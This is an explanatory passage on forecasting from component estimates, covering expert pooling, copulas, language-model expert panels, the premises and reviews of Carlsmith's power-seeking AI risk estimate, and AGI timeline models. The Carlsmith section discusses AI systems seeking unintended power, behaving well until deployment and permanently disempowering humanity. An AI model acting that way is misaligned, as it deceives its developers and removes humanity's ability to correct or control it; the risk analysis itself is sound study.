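In the first row, both experts' answers imply a probability of 0.09, yet averaging the components first gives nearly three times that. In the second row, the experts' answers imply 0.81 and 0.01, which average 0.41, and averaging first gives much less. The two orders differ by the covariance, a measure of how far experts who are high on one component are also high on the other:

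average of the products = product of the averages + covariance.

The covariance is −0.16 in the first row and +0.16 in the second. Pooling odds doesn't solve the problem, since the second row then gives 0.17 if we multiply each expert's probabilities before pooling and 0.25 if we pool first.

The difference between averaging experts' overall probabilities and averaging their estimates for each step can grow with the number of steps. If one expert gives 0.9 to each of six steps and another gives 0.5, multiplying each expert's estimates gives 0.53 and 0.016, which average to 0.27. Averaging the estimates first gives 0.7 for each step, or 0.12 overall.

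Multiplying each expert's component probabilities together before averaging across experts is like assuming that one expert is right about everything, without knowing which. That makes sense if a general view of AI shapes all of an expert's answers. Averaging the experts' estimates of each component before multiplying allows for different experts being right about different components. It makes more sense if the experts' errors on different components are unrelated, and it is the only option if each expert answers only some of the questions.

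Agreement on the final figure can also be a coincidence. If Expert 1 in the first row specializes in A and Expert 2 in B, the analyst might reasonably multiply their answers in their own specialties, 0.9 and 0.9, to get 0.81. An analyst should therefore calculate the answer in both orders and, if the results differ much, find out why the experts disagree.

Pooling can make events dependent even when every expert thinks they are independent. Suppose both experts in the second row think that A and B are independent. The average probability of both events is 0.41 and the average probability of A is 0.5, so the pooled probability of B given A is 0.41 / 0.5 = 0.82. If A happens, the expert who gave high probabilities is more likely to be right, which makes B more likely too. Werner and colleagues note that several common pooling methods fail to preserve independence, though they argue that this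 matters less if the experts have agreed on a diagram of which variables affect which.

### Doubts that go together

One expert's uncertainty can have the same effect. Conditional probabilities allow for dependence between events, such as a flawed test and weak monitoring that both result from a rushed release. But a single unknown may also make the expert unsure of several of the probabilities themselves. For example, someone who doesn't know how seriously a company takes safety may be unsure how likely its testing and its monitoring are to fail.

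Suppose an expert thinks the probability that testing fails is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.6, and thinks the same about the probability that monitoring fails after testing has failed. Each probability averages 0.4. If the expert's uncertainties about the two are unrelated, the average probability that both safeguards fail is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. If both probabilities are 0.6 at a careless company and 0.2 at a careful one, the average is (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.6) / 2 = 0.20. With four such safeguards, the average probability that all fail is 0.026 in the first case and 0.066 in the second.

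A perfectly coherent expert would already have allowed for this by giving monitoring a 0.5 probability of failing if testing has failed, since failed testing suggests a careless company. The probability that both fail is then 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. Experts who consider each component separately may overlook this connection. The analyst needs to ask whether they allowed for it, because if they did, linking the two doubts in the model would count it twice.

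### Monte Carlo simulation and copulas

With many components and a range for each, the calculation is too complicated to do by hand. In a *Monte Carlo simulation*, a computer draws a random value for each component from the expert's distribution, calculates the answer, and repeats this thousands of times. The results form a distribution for the answer.

Suppose an expert's median estimates are 100 successful cyberattacks a year and a cost of $1 million per attack. For each quantity, the expert is 90% sure that the truth is within a factor of five of the median, and the uncertainty follows a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale. In one draw, the computer might pick the 80th percentile for the number of attacks, which is 228, and the 30th percentile for the cost, which is about $600,000. The yearly loss in that draw is about $136 million.

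If the computer draws the two percentiles independently, high numbers of attacks come with high costs only by chance. A copula makes the percentiles tend to rise and fall together, without changing the distribution of either quantity. If the link were perfect, the 80th percentile for attacks would always come with the 80th percentile for cost, and the loss in that draw would be $519 million. Using a normal copula, the most common kind, many draws would give roughly these results:

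| Correlation | Median loss | Mean loss | 95th percentile | Chance of more than $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $260 million | $970 million | 5% |
| 0.5 | $100 million | $420 million | $1.6 billion | 9% |
| 1 | $100 million | $680 million | $2.5 billion | 12% |

Assuming independence doesn't change the median here, so an analyst who checks only the median won't notice a problem. But if the true correlation is 0.5, the assumption makes the mean 38% too low and the 95th percentile 40% too low. If the quantities were negatively correlated, it would make both too high.

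Most experts can't estimate a correlation directly, but they can answer a conditional question. In this example, the analyst could ask how likely the cost per attack is to be above its median if the number of attacks is above its median. An answer of one half means no correlation, and two thirds corresponds to a correlation of 0.5. Werner and colleagues describe a similar question that researchers put to eight experts about heavy rain in the Netherlands. An equally weighted average of their answers implied a correlation of about 0.3 between the length and amount of rainfall, while the true figure was about 0.6. Weighting the experts by performance brought the estimate close to 0.6, but the researchers seem to have used the same rainfall data to set the weights and test the result. The experts who were best at estimating single quantities were not always the best at estimating dependence.

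The choice of copula matters most for extreme outcomes. Under a normal copula with a correlation of 0.5, when the number of attacks is in its top 5%, the cost is also in its top 5% in 24% of cases. For the top 1%, the figure falls to 13%. If a powerful new hacking tool could push both quantities to extremes at once, a normal copula understates the chance that both are extreme together.

Murray and colleagues avoid copulas. If they know of a shared cause, such as an attacker's skill, they can add it to the network as a variable. They also take all the values in each draw from one randomly chosen expert, which is equivalent to multiplying each expert's estimates together before averaging across experts. In the example where one expert gave 0.9 for both components and the other gave 0.1 for both, the average is 0.41. Choosing an expert separately for each component would give 0.25.

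Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their models don't link the number of attackers to the chance of success, although easier attacks should attract more people. Their ranges describe uncertainty about average values, so the 95th percentile of their results is a high estimate of the expected loss, and the loss in an unusually bad year could be much larger.

### Language models as experts

Murray and colleagues say estimating the components of a single risk model can take experts up to a month of part-time work. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, therefore replace the experts with a language model. They run five copies of the model, each with a description of a different specialist, such as a malware analyst or a security compliance officer. Each copy gives an estimate and its reasons. Another copy then summarises the answers without attributing them, and the five copies revise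 their estimates.

Most components of a risk model have no known answer, so Lorenz and Fritz tested the panels on numbers they could check. Three cybersecurity benchmarks have published success rates for 10 to 23 AI agents. The researchers hid one result at a time, showed the panel the others, and asked for the missing figure. Panels of GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 had average errors of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. Guessing the other agents' average success rate gave errors of 12.3 to 20.0 points.

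The estimates were good, but filling a gap in a table of similar results is easier than estimating how criminals will behave. The panels answered only once, so the test doesn't show whether the rounds of revision help. When the researchers hid the names of the agents and the benchmarks, the estimates lost most of their accuracy. The models evidently relied on information about particular AI systems, and they may have much less information about a new kind of attacker.

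Lorenz and Fritz also compared the panels with human experts. In an earlier study, two groups of experts had estimated how much AI would help with malware, and their answers differed by an average of 16.6 points. GPT-5.1's answers differed from the first group's by 5.0 points, and Claude's by 12.8. Because the two human groups disagreed so much, a model's agreement with one of them is weak evidence of accuracy. In other comparisons, models and people disagreed most about open-ended quantities, such as the number of attackers, and about the distant future.

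One disagreement came from the wording of a question. According to the background material for a ransomware estimate, 30% of victims pay, and those who do pay an average of $550,000. The question was meant to be about the average payment, but four of the five panellists in each panel started from the product of the two figures, $165,000. A risk model that then multiplied their estimates by the payment rate would have counted that rate twice. The researchers found the mistake by reading the panellists' reasoning, then reworded the question and ran it again, which would have been expensive with a human panel.

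The panels were less reliable at judging their own uncertainty. Their plausible ranges contained the true success rate in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Giving one model five specialist descriptions also does not produce five independent experts. In the ransomware study, panellists running on the same model differed by 2.4 points in the first round and by only 0.5 after seeing the summary. When the same specialist ran on different models, the answers differed by 4.8 points at first and by 4.4 afterwards. An analyst who wants a range of opinion should therefore use several models and record their first answers. Because it is practical to ask models hundreds of calibration questions, the analyst could also weight them by performance, provided the answers were not in their training data.

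## Estimating the risk of catastrophe from a chain of premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) contains the best-known component forecast of AI catastrophe. Carlsmith split the claim that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 into six premises, gave each a probability, and multiplied them to get about 5%. A dozen reviewers and a group of superforecasters later estimated probabilities for the same premises. Their totals range from almost zero to more than 77%, and comparing their estimates for each premise shows where they disagree.

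Carlsmith defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures humanity could realistically have. He considers only catastrophes that AI causes by seeking power its developers never meant it to have, and excludes those that people cause by misusing AI.

### The six premises

The premises concern AI systems that Carlsmith calls APS (advanced, planning and strategically aware). These systems outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, and they base those plans on a reasonably accurate model of what they could do with power over people. Power helps with almost any objective, so an APS system with a faulty objective would have an incentive to gain power and keep it.

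Each probability in the table assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. By 2070, it becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
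| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Premise 1 rests on Carlsmith's own forecast of AI progress, which the report doesn't defend, and he invites readers to substitute theirs. His main doubt about premise 2 is that collections of specialised systems might do most jobs well enough without planning or strategic awareness. Premise 3 gets only 40% because it compares the difficulty of building safe systems with that of building unsafe ones that companies would still deploy. Safe systems may be hard to build, but ordinary testing should expose many unsafe ones, and companies have good reasons not to deploy a system that fails. The exceptions are systems that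 behave well until they are deployed, and companies that deploy a failing system because a competitor might.

The trillion dollars of damage in premise 4 is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Carlsmith expects smaller failures to come first, so premise 4 requires people to respond too weakly to these "warning shots". Premise 5 requires them to fail again once the damage is enormous. He admits that he hadn't thought very much about premise 6.

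Carlsmith describes the numbers as unstable. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood, and deliberately low and high inputs gave totals of about 1% and 40%. He would also add a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes that don't fit all six premises. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five premises is enough to raise the product to 12%, and subtracting ten from each lowers it to 1.8%.

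Someone who now regards premise 1 as certain can set it to 100%, which gives 7.9% if nothing else changes. But the probabilities of the later premises probably should change too, because Carlsmith's 40% for premise 3 covers every arrival date up to 2070, and an early arrival leaves less time to learn how to build such systems safely. Nate Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, would give humanity much better odds if they arrived after 2070.

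### Reviewers and superforecasters

Twelve reviewers published their probabilities. Their median estimate of the overall risk is about 3%, but the philosopher David Thorstad gave 0.00002% and Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave more than 77%.

Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that employed Carlsmith, then funded a larger review through a $231,000 contract with the forecasting company Good Judgment. The project had begun under the FTX Future Fund, which collapsed with its parent company in 2022. In September 2022, 21 superforecasters, ten of them with expertise in AI, answered Carlsmith's questions individually. They and other superforecasters then used a shared platform, where they could challenge one another and change their answers. After a final round in May 2023, Good Judgment took the median of the final forecasts on each question.

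The table compares these medians with the answers of Carlsmith, Thorstad, and two forecasters more worried than Carlsmith (Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland).

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Product | Stated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 44% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% | 30% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% | 5% |
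| Superforecasters, May 2023 | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |

The superforecasters' medians for the first three premises multiply to 42%, twice Carlsmith's 21%. For the last three, they multiply to 0.5%, compared with his 25%. The biggest difference is on premise 5, because the superforecasters thought people would very probably keep or regain control even after a trillion dollars of damage. The superforecasters didn't expect slower progress or an easier alignment problem than Carlsmith did, which the totals alone don't show.

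Carlsmith lowered his own estimate only slightly in response. The written reviews hadn't persuaded him, and he was unsure how much to trust superforecasters on questions so far in the future. He also regards premise 6 as largely a matter of ethics, where a good forecasting record matters less. Replacing the superforecasters' 40% for that premise with his 95% would raise the product of their probabilities from 0.2% to 0.5%.

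### Why the superforecasters' answers don't multiply

The superforecasters' median stated total is about five times the product of their medians. The order of pooling may explain part of the gap, because the median of forecasters' products can differ from the product of their medians even when each forecaster's total equals the product of their own probabilities. The gap can also go the other way. In the September 2022 answers, the medians multiply to 0.9%, but the median stated total was 0.3%. Using the mean instead of the median made a bigger difference, since the mean of the 18 totals given as single numbers was 2.6%.

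The final medians are inconsistent with each other. The medians for the first five premises multiply to 0.5%, yet the median for all six together is 1%, and adding a premise can't raise the probability. This doesn't prove that any individual was incoherent, because the medians for different questions may come from different forecasters.

Good Judgment's survey asked each superforecaster whether the product of their premises differed from the probability they would have given directly, and in which direction. The public spreadsheet of the September answers allows a similar comparison. For 13 of the 21, the stated total matches the product of their own premises, allowing for rounding. They had probably multiplied, in which case their totals don't show what they would have estimated directly. Four people gave clearly different totals:

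| Superforecaster | Product of premises | Stated total |
|---|---|---|
| AI expert 4 | 0.007% | 5% |
| AI expert 9 | 0.4% | 15% |
| Non-expert 1 | 2.8% | 5% |
| Non-expert 6 | 16% | 12% |

The remaining four answers are too incomplete or ambiguous to compare. For example, one person skipped a premise, and another gave a total of "20% or around 0%".

The two largest gaps may be misunderstandings. Both forecasters gave the same figure for the total as for premise 5, and both totals break the conjunction rule because they exceed the product of the first five premises. Leaving those two aside, one person's total was above the product and one person's was below it. This is not evidence of a general bias, but two people are probably too few to reveal one. Among the earlier reviewers, Kokotajlo gave a total of 65% when the premises multiplied to 44%, and had worried that multiplying stages gives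 answers that are too low.

The superforecasters also answered a separate question. Assuming that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists by 2070, they gave a 6% probability that losing control of it will destroy humanity or drastically curtail its potential by 2200. This looks inconsistent with 1%, but the 6% is conditional. They gave AGI by 2070 a probability of 40%, so the two answers together imply

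0.40 × 0.06 = 0.024,

or 2.4%, from AGI that arrives by 2070. An extra 130 years could easily account for the difference between 1% and 2.4%. The question also doesn't require every one of Carlsmith's premises, such as strong incentives or a trillion dollars of damage from power-seeking. The two estimates are therefore compatible, although the definitions differ so much that many other pairs of numbers would be too.

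The superforecasters judged APS systems by 2070 to be twice as likely as AGI by 2070. The definitions differ here too, so the estimates don't contradict each other, but Carlsmith doubted that the difference justified so large a gap.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Some of Carlsmith's critics think that multiplying the probabilities of successive stages can make almost any event look unlikely. Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrates the error in *The multiple stage fallacy* with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican presidential nomination and put Trump's chances at 2%, but Trump won.

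If six stages each have a probability of 50%, their joint probability is 1.6%. At 85% each it is 38%, and at 95% it is 74%. A forecaster who says 85% for each stage when 95% is right, because 95% sounds overconfident, therefore roughly halves the joint probability. *Multiple stage fallacy* gives an example of how reasonable probabilities can sound overconfident. In late March 2016, prediction markets gave Trump about a 75% chance of winning the nomination. That might have meant an 80% chance of winning enough delegates, and a 90% chance of getting through the convention if he did. Without the market to cite, a forecaster who said 90% could have expected a warning about overconfidence.

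Trump's victory doesn't show that 2% was wrong, since events with a probability of 2% sometimes happen. Yudkowsky's first complaint, quoted in Jeff Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), doesn't depend on the election result. Silver was probably judging the later stages by what he believed about Trump in 2015. He should have asked what he would believe after watching Trump succeed at every earlier stage.

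Accounting for earlier failures can greatly change the estimated risk. Suppose there is an even chance that society handles AI carelessly, in which case each of six safeguards independently has a 90% chance of failing. Otherwise, each independently has a 10% chance. At the start, then, each safeguard has a 50% chance of failing. If the first fails, carelessness becomes much more likely, and the second safeguard's chance of failing rises to 82%. If both fail, the third has an 89% chance of failing, and each later safeguard has about a 90% chance if all the earlier ones have failed. The probability that all six fail is 27%, but using 50% for every safeguard would give 1.6%.

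Grossi (2025) makes a related argument in *What are the odds?* about models in which catastrophe happens only if several layers of protection fail. Grossi argues that even someone with no idea how reliable the layers are should give catastrophe a higher probability than might first seem right, because of how the layers depend on one another.

### Soares, Lifland and Carlsmith's replies

Soares argued that people who try to sound reasonably uncertain about each of *n* stages end up with an overall probability near 1 in 2ⁿ. That is about 1.5% for six stages and 12.5% for the three-premise version in Carlsmith's appendix. Carlsmith's 5% estimate lies between the two, so Soares worried that it came mostly from the format.

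Kokotajlo's premises multiply to 44% and Thorstad's to 0.00002%, so the format alone doesn't determine the answer. Soares's numbers give a rough idea of the format's effect, since they multiply to 77% with three premises and 69% with six. That is a factor of about 1.5 in odds, and the same correction would raise Carlsmith's total only to about 7%. One person's quick estimates don't establish the size of the bias, especially as Soares knew about it, but they suggest that most of the disagreement with Carlsmith is about AI rather than the format.

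Carlsmith's three premises have probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which also multiply to about 5%. But he had tried to make the versions consistent, so their agreement isn't independent evidence. He also restated the argument in terms of how humanity could avoid catastrophe, which gave a 95% chance of avoiding it. Soares objected that this version is still lopsided, because it lets humanity survive if any one of several things goes right. With six such chances at 50% each, humanity would survive with probability 63/64.

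Soares's alternative is to make survival the conjunction. In one illustration, humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and a research community that takes alignment seriously and competently. Probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% give survival a chance of only 22.5%. Soares stressed that these weren't his real estimates. Carlsmith replied that humanity might survive without all three. If it had an even chance whenever at least one was missing, survival would have a probability of

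0.225 + 0.775 × 0.5 = 0.61.

The answer therefore depends heavily on a number that Soares's list leaves out.

Lifland also wanted forecasters to think about what success requires. It would mean reaching a position in which people can be fairly confident that nobody will deploy an AI system that disempowers humanity, much like a winning position in a strategy board game. Lifland thought Carlsmith's premises encourage people to imagine one dangerous system and forget how many developers there might be. If ten developers each had an independent 10% chance of deploying a dangerous system, the chance that at least one did would be 65%.

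Carlsmith agreed that the report could say more about reaching such a state, but he thought forecasting a good future in general would bring in too many other subjects, such as human misuse of AI and disasters unrelated to it. Lifland got 30% from Carlsmith's six premises and put the probability of any existential catastrophe involving AI at 35% to 40%, which suggests that the routes to catastrophe the premises leave out matter less than the probabilities assigned to the premises.

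Carlsmith's broader reply was that some claims really are conjunctions, such as a prediction that someone will win the lottery and then, on New Year's Day, be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. Multiplying the probabilities of its parts is the right way to judge such a claim, and leaving it whole would hide how improbable it is. He thought that an underlying factor affecting several premises should be made a premise too. He named fast AI progress and general incompetence in society's response as possible factors, and was considering a higher probability for premise 5 because it seemed closely tied to premise 4. But he saw no strong connection between how hard alignment is and when APS systems will arrive.

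Direct estimates are also biased, but usually upward, because people often seem to average probabilities that they should multiply, as the students in the marble experiments did. Someone who averaged Carlsmith's six probabilities would get 64%. That error would be far larger than the one the multiple-stage fallacy is likely to cause.

Listing alternative routes to catastrophe can also inflate an estimate, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes. If ten independent routes each have a probability of 2%, the chance that at least one occurs is 18%. If a forecaster gives each route 5%, which still seems low, the combined estimate is 40%.

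Carlsmith's total could therefore be too high or too low. His premises leave out some routes to catastrophe, which makes the total too low, and he may have been too reluctant to give high conditional probabilities. The case for his method is that a critic can point to the premise that needs changing.

### Ranges instead of single numbers

In the contest essay *'Dissolving' AI Risk* (also published online under the name Froolow), Bates replaces the single probabilities in Carlsmith's model with distributions. The essay's headline estimate of the probability of catastrophe from out-of-control AI is 1.6%. Bates also concludes that the risk is more likely than not below 3%, and argues that averages are misleading when the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude.

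Two premises are enough to show how this works. Suppose each is equally likely to have a probability of 0.1 or 0.9, and the two are unrelated. There are four equally likely worlds, with these risks:

| | Second premise 0.1 | Second premise 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| **First premise 0.1** | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| **First premise 0.9** | 0.09 | 0.81 |

The risk is below 10% in three of the four worlds, but the average risk is 25%, the same as if each premise had a probability of 0.5. As with pooled experts, only covariance changes the average. The average rises if the premises' probabilities tend to be high or low together, and stays the same if they are independent, however wide their ranges are.

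Bates's lower headline figure comes from the geometric mean of the odds, which would give 13% in this example. On the forum version, *Dissolving AI risk*, one commenter asked what could justify using this mean across possible worlds. Another defended it as a good default, with exceptions, for combining forecasts from people of similar standing. That defence makes sense if each world represents a different expert's opinion, but if the worlds represent one person's uncertainty, the law of total probability requires the ordinary average. A person who thinks the four worlds above are equally likely should therefore give catastrophe a probability of 25%.

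If the distribution shows that most of the risk lies in a few possible worlds, research into which kind of world we live in could change the forecast a great deal. But Bates keeps Carlsmith's chain of premises fixed, so the ranges don't cover the possibility that the chain is wrong.

### Direct estimates from 2026

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In May and June 2026 it asked for the probability that AI would cause a global catastrophe, defined as the death of over a tenth of the world's population within five years. Forecasters answered for two scenarios, without going through a chain of premises. In the slow one, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting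 Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers:

| AI progress to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

An overall forecast needs a probability for each scenario. If the rapid scenario had a 40% chance and the slow one 60%, ignoring anything in between, the risk by 2050 would be 2.6%. Any other probabilities for the two scenarios would still give a risk between 1% and 5%. A chain of premises doesn't limit the result in this way, which is one reason Carlsmith's reviewers could reach such different estimates.

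The rapid scenario roughly corresponds to Carlsmith's first premise coming true by 2030. With that premise set to 100%, his premises multiply to 7.9%, and the experts' answers for 2050 and 2100 are on either side of that figure. The two forecasts concern different events, which weakens the support this agreement provides. LEAP's question covers mass deaths from an AI-assisted war or a terrorist attack, which Carlsmith leaves out, but not a permanent loss of human control that kills few people, which he includes. The death of one person in ten also wouldn't necessarily be an existential catastrophe.

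Probability estimates for smaller disasters depend just as much on definitions. In the same survey, the median superforecaster gave a 70% probability that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage by 2050. Experts gave 62% and the public 35%. Good Judgment's superforecasters had given probabilities for the first four premises that multiply to about 10%, but their question required ten times as much damage, all of it caused by AI systems seeking power.

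Earlier direct forecasts suggest that the choice of forecasters may affect the estimate more than whether they multiply probabilities. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute also ran, the median superforecaster put the probability of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity at 0.73% by 2050 and 2.13% by 2100. AI experts gave 5% and 12%. After working through the premises, Good Judgment's superforecasters estimated 1% by 2070, compared with Carlsmith's initial estimate of 5%. Experts and superforecasters differed by a similar factor with and without the chain, so the multiple-stage fallacy is unlikely to be the main reason that superforecasters give lower numbers.

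## Forecasting AI capabilities from component estimates

Forecasters use components in two ways to predict when AI will reach a given level of ability. Some choose a date and multiply the probabilities of everything that has to happen by then, as Carlsmith did to estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe. Others estimate quantities, such as how much computing power an AI system would need and how fast the supply is growing, and calculate the date from those.

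### Ten steps to transformative AGI

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) took the first approach in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, their entry in an Open Philanthropy essay contest. The contest's judges put the probability of AGI by 2043 at between about 10% and 45%. The contest defined AGI as AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took this to mean AI that costs $25 an hour or less, including any robot bodies, and is already in use on a large scale. An AI as intelligent as a person but too expensive to replace most workers would not count.

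Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded.

| Step, by 2043 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| 2. They find a way for AGI to learn faster than humans do | 40% | 24% |
| 3. Running costs fall below $25 an hour for the work of one person | 16% | 3.8% |
| 4. Industry invents cheap, good robots and builds them at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
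| 5. Production of chips and electricity grows enough | 46% | 1.1% |
| 6. Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
| 7. AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| 8. War doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
| 9. Pandemics don't | 90% | 0.42% |
| 10. Severe depressions don't | 95% | 0.40% |

Some of these numbers are informed guesses. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders supported the first with 31 predictions of when self-driving cars would arrive, 27 of which had already proved too optimistic. They calculated the third from other estimates. They estimated that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, and thought it 80% likely that AGI would need within a factor of 10,000 of that. They also judged that hardware was about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than the brain and would improve by a factor of 100 at most. Hardware would then still be at least 1,000 times less cost-efficient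 than the brain, so AGI would have to run on less than a thousandth of the brain's computation. A normal distribution on a logarithmic scale gives this a probability of 17%, close to their 16%.

They conceded that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", and replied to two objections they expected. One was that they had overlooked other routes to AGI. They answered that their steps didn't assume any particular algorithm, though they did assume that AGI would run on ordinary silicon chips. The other was that their probabilities weren't truly conditional, which is the main error in the multiple-stage fallacy. They answered that they had assumed a world on its way to AGI would build chip factories and power plants far faster than today's, and would also face more regulation and a higher risk of war.

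The second reply is less convincing for step 3. The 17% above comes from the brain and hardware estimates, without assuming that steps 1 and 2 have succeeded. Researchers mostly discover algorithms by running them on the computers they have. If they have found algorithms for AGI by 2043, those algorithms probably need less computation than a forecaster would have guessed beforehand, so the conditional probability should be higher than 17%.

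The ten probabilities have a geometric mean of 58%. That mean would have to be 79% for their product to reach 10%, the judges' lowest figure, and 92% for it to reach 45%.

No one can settle the steps about war, pandemics and depressions until close to 2043, but there is already evidence about the software. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) gave a 35% to 65% probability that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. If that happens, steps 1 and 2 will be largely complete. Setting both to 100% raises the product to 1.7%, and setting step 3 to 100% as well raises it to 10%. The rest of the disagreement is about robots, factories and politics, which forecasts of white-collar automation do not cover.

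### Dividing the distance by the speed

A chain like this gives a probability for one date. A model built from quantities can give the date itself. In the simplest version,

years to go = log(amount needed ÷ amount now) ÷ log(yearly growth factor).

Forecasters have long used the human brain to estimate how much computation AGI would need. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 moved the date to 2040. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, *Biological Anchors*, estimated the computation needed to train such a system. She took a weighted average of several estimates based on biology and compared it with the growth of *effective compute*, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. Her forecast centred on the 2050s, which now looks about twenty years too late.

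Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) traces the error mostly to one input. Cotra expected algorithms to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, but they actually became about 3 times as efficient. She had relied mainly on one paper about image recognition, in which the computation needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months. That equals a 1.7-fold improvement each year, which she adjusted downwards. She also said she had spent less time on this input than on any of the other main ones.

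Suppose AGI needs 10¹² times the effective compute of the best model in 2020. If effective compute grows by a factor of 3.6 a year, as Cotra expected, getting there takes 21.6 years. At the actual rate of 10.7, it takes 11.7 years. Correcting only the figure for algorithms gives 13.1 years. An error of a factor of ten in the amount needed moves the date by less than two years at either rate. The growth rate mattered much more than the stranger biological estimates that critics spent a lot of effort on, such as the computation done by every animal brain in evolutionary history.

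### The AI Futures Project's first models

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who both gave high probabilities to Carlsmith's premises, work at the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* estimated the arrival date of a "superhuman coder", an AI that does a company's coding 30 times as fast as its best engineer. One of its methods used *time horizons* measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. An AI's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes about half the time, measured by how long they would take a human expert. The forecaster estimates how long the horizon would have to be for a superhuman coder, and how quickly the horizon doubles.

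Measurements of the current horizon are imprecise. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 3.6 doublings above the bottom. If the horizon doubles every four months, this uncertainty about the starting point makes the forecast uncertain by more than a year.

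The horizon needed is a judgement, and so is the shape of the trend. Suppose the horizon starts at 12 hours and the first doubling takes four months:

| Horizon needed | Every doubling takes four months | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last |
|---|---|---|
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 30 months | 22 months |
| Three working years (6,000 hours) | 36 months | 24 months |
| Infinite | Never | 40 months |

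With accelerating doublings, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, so the choice between a one-year and a three-year horizon hardly matters. But the result depends on the assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and nobody has measured that figure directly. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* suggests that rigorous-looking research helped the scenario spread, and points out that none of the scenario's authors considered 2027 the median year for the events it describes.

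The AI Futures Project later acknowledged both problems. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear which time horizon would be long enough, or whether any finite horizon would be, and that people strongly disagree about how much the trend should accelerate.

### Forecasting from coding speed

Their August 2026 update therefore prefers a different input, *coding uplift*, which is how many times faster engineers at AI companies work because of AI. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the update assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. The milestone is an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. These are Kokotajlo's median inputs:

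| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift now | 2 | Judged from a METR study that found 1.04 to 1.2, an Anthropic staff survey that gave 4, and other estimates |
| Doubling time of uplift minus 1 | 5 months | Anthropic surveys suggest about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo raised this after hearing colleagues' views |
| Uplift of an automated coder | 20 | Judged. The project's full model gives 32 |

Uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings. At five months per doubling, that is 21 months, so the automated coder arrives around May 2028.

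None of the inputs is a straightforward measurement. METR thinks its study underestimated uplift because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) adds that many developers now have several AI agents working at once, which complicates measures based on how long a task takes. The Anthropic survey relies on staff estimating their own speed, and they may well exaggerate. If they always exaggerate uplift minus 1 by the same factor, though, the estimated doubling time is unaffected, and a factor of two would make the forecast only one doubling time too early.

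### Varying one input at a time

*Sensitivity analysis* changes a model's inputs to find out which of them drive the result. A similar model with invented inputs shows how it works. Suppose that in January 2027 uplift is 1.5, uplift minus 1 doubles every six months, and the automated coder needs an uplift of 25. Then

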